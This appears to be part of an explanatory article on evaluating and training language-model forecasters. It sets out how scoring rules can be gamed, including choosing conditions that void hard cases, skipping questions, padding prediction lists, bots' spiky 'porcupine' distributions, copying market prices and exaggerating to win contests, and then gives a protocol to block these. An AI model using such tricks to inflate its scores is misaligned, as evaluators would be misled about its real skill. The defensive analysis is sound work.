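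If the judge gives no credit for evasive answers, a model scores best by guessing, however unsure it is, and has no incentive to report its uncertainty. Sarfati and colleagues note that training on right-or-wrong rewards can make a model more accurate but worse calibrated, because these rewards don't distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess. They describe a remedy by Damani and colleagues, in which the model also states its confidence and the reward includes a Brier penalty on that number. If the model has probability q of being right and reports q as its confidence, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². A model that is 40% sure and says so therefore receives 0.16 on average, while an evasive answer gets 0 if it is treated as a wrong answer with zero confidence.

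Hedging can also raise a forecaster's expected score when the evaluator resolves some questions wrongly. If the evaluator marks 4% of questions wrongly, the best report is the probability that the evaluator will record a yes, which differs slightly from the probability of the event. A forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance should then report 0.01 × 0.96 + 0.99 × 0.04 = 4.9%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* demonstrates this for the log score, which heavily penalizes a confident forecast that is wrongly marked. Switching to another proper score wouldn't remove the incentive, so the evaluator has to resolve the questions more accurately.

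### Choosing the conditions

The realised-branch rule is proper for any given condition, but it doesn't stop forecasters from choosing conditions that exclude difficult cases from scoring. Suppose a model can write its own conditional forecasts and puts the overall chance of a price fall at 22%. It forecasts a 2% chance that the price will fall if the ban stays, no new supplier appears and there is no recession. If the 2% is accurate, the model's expected Brier score is 0.02 whenever the forecast counts, compared with 0.17 for an unconditional forecast of 22%. When a recession pushes the price down, the evaluator voids the forecast.

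A proper score can't penalize this hedging, because the model hasn't misreported anything. The evaluator can prevent it by writing the conditions and requiring a forecast for every branch, including "otherwise", so that one forecast is always scored. In the example, suppose there is a 30% chance that at least one of the model's assumptions fails. The price must then fall in about 69% of those cases to give 22% overall, and the expected score over both branches is 0.078.

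Sometimes the evaluator wants the model to choose the conditions, to test whether it can identify which events matter. The evaluator can then have a second forecaster answer the same questions and grade the model on the difference between their scores. A condition that makes the question easy for the model also makes it easy for the second forecaster, so the model gains little by choosing it. The evaluator should also publish the share of forecasts it annulled.

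### Choosing which questions to answer

Skipping hard questions has the same effect as annulling them. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are about events with a 5% chance and half are about coin tosses. A perfect forecaster who answers everything averages a Brier score of 0.149, while one who answers only the first half averages 0.0475.

Metaculus deals with this in its bot tournaments by adding up relative scores. The peer score on a question is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else. Easy questions bring no advantage, because the others do well on them too. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, forecasters get zero for questions they skip and are ranked by the sum of their peer scores. In spring 2026, two bots had averages that would have put them in the top five of 173. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* placed them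 21st and 41st, because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. Their high averages may also have been luck, which is why Metaculus says it ranks by the sum.

If skipped questions score zero, a bot can still raise its total by skipping the types it expects to do worse than average on, such as numerical questions. ForecastBench instead fills in missing forecasts at 50% and lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions. Skipping a question is then the same as forecasting 50%, which can't beat an honest forecast under a proper score.

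ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty, since its entrants answer different sets of questions. As Bastani and colleagues explain, plain Brier scores worked only while everyone answered the same ones. On market questions, the tournament leaderboard now subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's own. To make the result easier to read, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of the questions and converts the total into a "Brier Index":

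index = 100 × (1 − √score).

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one who always says 50% scores 50 on questions of average difficulty. The square root makes the index improper for a single question, where it reduces to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. After a reader pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged it and replied that the ranking was unaffected. That is correct as long as the benchmark averages the scores before taking the root. Taking the root of each question's score first would reward forecasters for giving more extreme probabilities than they believe.

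The index can also change without any change in the forecasts. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, but their market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the benchmark had added harder questions. Their adjusted score, before conversion to the index, stayed the same.

Waiting is another way to make a question easier. Metaculus opens each bot question for only an hour and a half, so all the bots have roughly the same news. On its main site, where forecasters can update for months, it averages the score over the whole life of the question. A question about whether a person will land on the Moon before 2030, for example, can only resolve early as a yes. If the average stopped at the resolution, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by giving each remaining day a score of zero. A question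 about whether an export ban will end before a deadline needs the same rule.

### Adding conditions and predictions

A model can make an ordinary forecast look conditional by attaching an irrelevant event. For example, it might give a price fall a 22% chance if it rains in Paris on 1 July and a 22% chance if it doesn't. Both numbers are correct, and the answer scores the same as the plain forecast. If the model attaches ten such conditions to one easy question, it gets credit for the same forecast ten times.

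The evaluator can estimate the value of each condition beforehand and discard those that have almost none. It can also credit only the improvement over a plain forecast, which is 0.0576 for the export ban and zero for the rain in Paris. The plain forecast should come from someone other than the model. Otherwise the model could report 0.5 instead of 0.22 for the plain question and raise its apparent improvement from 0.0576 to 0.136.

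Long lists cause a similar problem when an evaluator counts only the hits. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vela*, had models predict what users of a social media platform would do next, such as which products they would buy. A model could list any number of predictions, and its score was

2 × correct predictions / (predictions listed + things that happened).

Suppose four events happened. A model that lists five predictions and gets three right scores 6/9, or 0.67, while a model that lists fifty and catches all four events scores only 8/54, or 0.15.

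This formula discourages padding but does not measure confidence. Adding a prediction raises the score roughly when its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model scoring 0.67 gains by including any prediction with more than about a 33% chance of being right. Readers can't tell whether the model thought an event it included was 35% or 95% likely. Asking for a probability on every item of a fixed list prevents padding and shows how confident the model is in each prediction.

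A fixed list of questions can still count one event several times. Anyone who correctly predicts a price below $78 will usually also be right about $79 and $80. Metaculus gives related questions like these less weight. In spring 2026, removing the weights from the bot-only questions would have left the same ten bots at the top, with the eighth and tenth swapped.

Some bot makers also exploited the format of numerical questions. Metaculus scores these by the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the correct value. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, some bots put all their probability on narrow spikes at the whole numbers. These spikes, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution", raised the bots' scores without making the forecasts any better, and human entrants couldn't easily draw them by hand. Metaculus now converts such questions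 into a format that offers only the possible answers.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives its tournament entrants the prediction market's price for each market question from ten days before forecasts were due. Submitting that price can be honest. A model with no better information may have good reason to adopt it as its estimate, and a proper score rewards the model for reporting it. But the score then measures the market's skill. ForecastBench's team, quoted by Good Judgment, found that GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

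Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a forecaster would do by copying every price. The figures are for 11 August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

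ForecastBench's own runs scored barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price. They improved by more than 16 points when they were given it, but they would have scored better still by submitting that price unchanged.

Dominus's main finding, that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were given, needs a correction. The statistical test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. The 527 entries also outnumber the 273 on the leaderboard and may include runs that never received a price.

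In a simpler count with no significance test, Dominus finds that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than a copy of the price that entrants did see. Most entrants therefore seem to add nothing to that price, but 442 is not the number who would have done better by copying it.

No entry beat the newer price after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median did beat it in uncorrected tests (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That is convincing for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024, but less so for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because of its high score on the same leaderboard.

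Dominus recommends publishing the copier's score next to everyone else's. This would give readers a meaningful zero point, but it wouldn't lower copiers' rankings. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus, points out that when everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the market's score lowers every forecaster's score by the same amount and leaves the rankings unchanged.

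The preprint instead measures how much the log score improves when a forecast is combined with the price. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, leading models added about 0.001, with no upward trend. Human superforecasters added about 0.09 in the only round with published human forecasts. If the price gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.70, an improvement of 0.09 would raise that probability to about 0.77, and an improvement of 0.001 would leave it at 0.70. The human figure comes from only 56 market questions. ForecastBench ran these models itself, and outside teams' systems with research tools did somewhat better. The measure is too noisy to rank individual models.

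A simpler remedy is to hide the market price from the forecasters. Metaculus collects its bots' forecasts before it reveals the human community's forecast, and it also hides the forecasts of its professionals. A bot can still find a price for the same event on another site. Conditional questions offer some protection, because few of them have a market, and copying the unconditional question's price into both branches usually worsens the expected score.

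### Gambling for first place

A contest that rewards only the winner can make exaggeration worthwhile even if every question has a proper score. Suppose twenty entrants forecast the prices of ten products. The same export ban affects all the prices, which otherwise move independently. The probabilities in the running example apply to each product, so the honest forecast for each is 0.22. The entrant with the best average Brier score wins, and a random draw breaks any tie.

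| The 19 rivals report | The entrant reports | Chance of first place | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 5% | 0.172 |
| 0.22 | 0.10 | 59% | 0.186 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.186 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 19% | 0.402 |

An entrant who bets that the ban will stay has a slightly worse expected score than an honest one, but is almost twelve times as likely to win. If all the rivals make the same bet, an entrant is more likely to win by betting on the unlikely result.

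Human contestants sometimes hedge for score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible. There is no clear evidence that language models do this, and according to the paper, current models are probably not consistent enough to do it. But a benchmark can produce a similar result even if no model is trying to win. If it tests many models with different biases, the one whose bias happened to suit the period will probably come first, and its score will overstate its skill. The paper recommends testing over several separate periods. The forecast dates have to differ as well as the outcome dates, so that a single event, such as an election or an export ban, can't determine the results in every period.

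Metaculus divides its prize money among forecasters instead of giving it all to the winner. Each forecaster's share is proportional to the square of their summed peer score, and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing. Metaculus describes this as "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters, given enough independent questions. Squaring still rewards some risk, because a sum with mean m and standard deviation s has an expected square of m² + s². A gamble that raises s without lowering m therefore increases the expected prize.

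The effect is small for strong forecasters. The winning bot in spring 2026 had a sum of 5,442, and the confidence interval around its average implies a standard deviation of about 540. The s² term therefore adds about 1% to the expected square. For a bot with the same standard deviation and an expected sum of 500, it would roughly double the expected square. Metaculus concedes that forecasters with peer scores near zero might win a little money by exaggerating, and advises them to ignore this.

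Metaculus also allows each user only one prize-eligible bot. In the contest above, someone who entered two bots, one reporting 0.10 and the other 0.70, against honest rivals would take first place about 78% of the time.

An organiser who can award only one prize can draw the winner by lottery. With n entrants and scores scaled from 0 to 1, each entrant's chance is 1/n plus 1/n times the difference between their score and the average of the others. The chances sum to 1, and each rises linearly with the entrant's own score, so honest reporting is again the best strategy. Reporting 0.10 against honest rivals would now lower the chance of winning from 5% to 4.93%. But luck largely decides who wins, which weakens the incentive to work hard on the forecasts.

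### Proper scores as training rewards

Developers can also use a scoring rule to train a model, and the choice between proper rules matters more there than the theory might suggest. For *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper rules. They trained it on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. The model wrote eight answers to each training question, and the training made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

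Turtel and colleagues used the Brier, log and spherical scores, along with two "beta" scores. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on differences between low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight on differences near 50%.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 |
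| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 |

Calibration error is again an average absolute gap. Of the test questions, 28.5% resolved yes, so forecasting 28.5% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.204. All five rewards improved the model, but in different ways.

The rules share the same best report, but they differ in how strongly they favour a good answer over a slightly worse one. Suppose an event happens and the training compares two of the model's answers. The table shows how much better the higher forecast scores:

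| Forecasts compared | Log | Brier | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 1.61 | 0.15 | 0.00003 |
| 0.58 and 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The log score weights the first difference eleven times as heavily as the second, and the Brier score weights it twice as heavily. Beta(8,8) gives the first almost no weight. With unlimited data and training these weights wouldn't matter, but the models had only 200 training steps and learned most from the differences their scoring rule weighted heavily. That probably explains why Beta(8,8), which gives almost no guidance on extreme forecasts, improved calibration so little.

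The smaller differences in the results are unreliable because Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once. When they repeated the Brier and log training three times each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and were still better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066. A statistical breakdown of the errors showed a more stable difference, in which Brier-trained models used relevant information better, while log-trained models had less bias and less random variation. The researchers used the same settings for every scoring rule, so tuning them separately for each rule might change the ranking.

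Details of the training method can undo the score's properness. A common version of the method divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group of answers. If the eight forecasts lie close together, this division makes the Brier penalty for a confident mistake the same size as the one for a cautious success. Training then pushes a forecast up whenever the event happens and down by the same amount whenever it doesn't. For an event with a 22% chance, the downward pushes are more frequent, so the forecast drifts towards zero, as it would under the plain-distance score. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the incentives of the proper rules.

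The researchers scored answers without a readable probability as −1 under the Brier rule, the worst possible score, and −8 under the log rule, where they had capped the worst valid forecast at about −6.9.

The experiment used only unconditional questions, so it doesn't show which rule would best teach conditional forecasting. Unlikely conditions would probably be the main difficulty, because they would rarely be met, leaving few questions to train the "if yes" branch.

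### An evaluation protocol

An evaluation of if-then forecasts can block these manoeuvres as follows:

1. **Publish the whole method first.** This includes the scoring rule, question weights, treatment of missing answers and prize formula. Metaculus warns that once results are known, someone can usually find a scoring method that supports the conclusion they prefer.
2. **Write the conditions and outcomes yourself.** Ask for the probability of the condition and a forecast for every branch, so that forecasters can't annul the hard cases.
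3. **Discard conditions that hardly affect the outcome.** Use a reference forecaster's estimates to find them. Forecasters then can't pass off plain forecasts as conditional ones.
4. **Fix the list of questions and give related ones a shared weight.** This removes the reward for long lists and for repeating one prediction in several forms.
5. **Require a number and fill gaps with a fixed default.** A default of 50% or a base rate set beforehand means that neither evasion nor skipping a question beats an honest answer. Report the share of missing answers separately.
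6. **Collect all forecasts in the same short period, before showing any prices or other people's forecasts.** This prevents waiting and makes copying harder. If forecasters do receive a price, enter a copy of it as a competitor.
7. **Seal the forecasts until the condition resolves, and rule on the condition before the outcome is known.** Forecasters then can't steer the decision or argue for the branch that suits them. If the decision maker needs to see the forecasts, use one of the scoring methods designed for advisers.
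8. **Score the condition and the realised branch with a strictly proper rule.** Leave annulled branches out of both the total and the count, and compare forecasters on the same questions. Don't add a bonus for confidence, which would reward exaggeration.
9. **Pay in proportion to the score, or hold a lottery based on it.** Allow one entry per owner and repeat the contest over separate periods, so that a single lucky bet doesn't decide the result.
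10. **Test a trained model on new questions with more than one proper score and a calibration check.** If the training used only plain questions, test conditional ones separately. This can reveal habits that the model learned from its particular reward.
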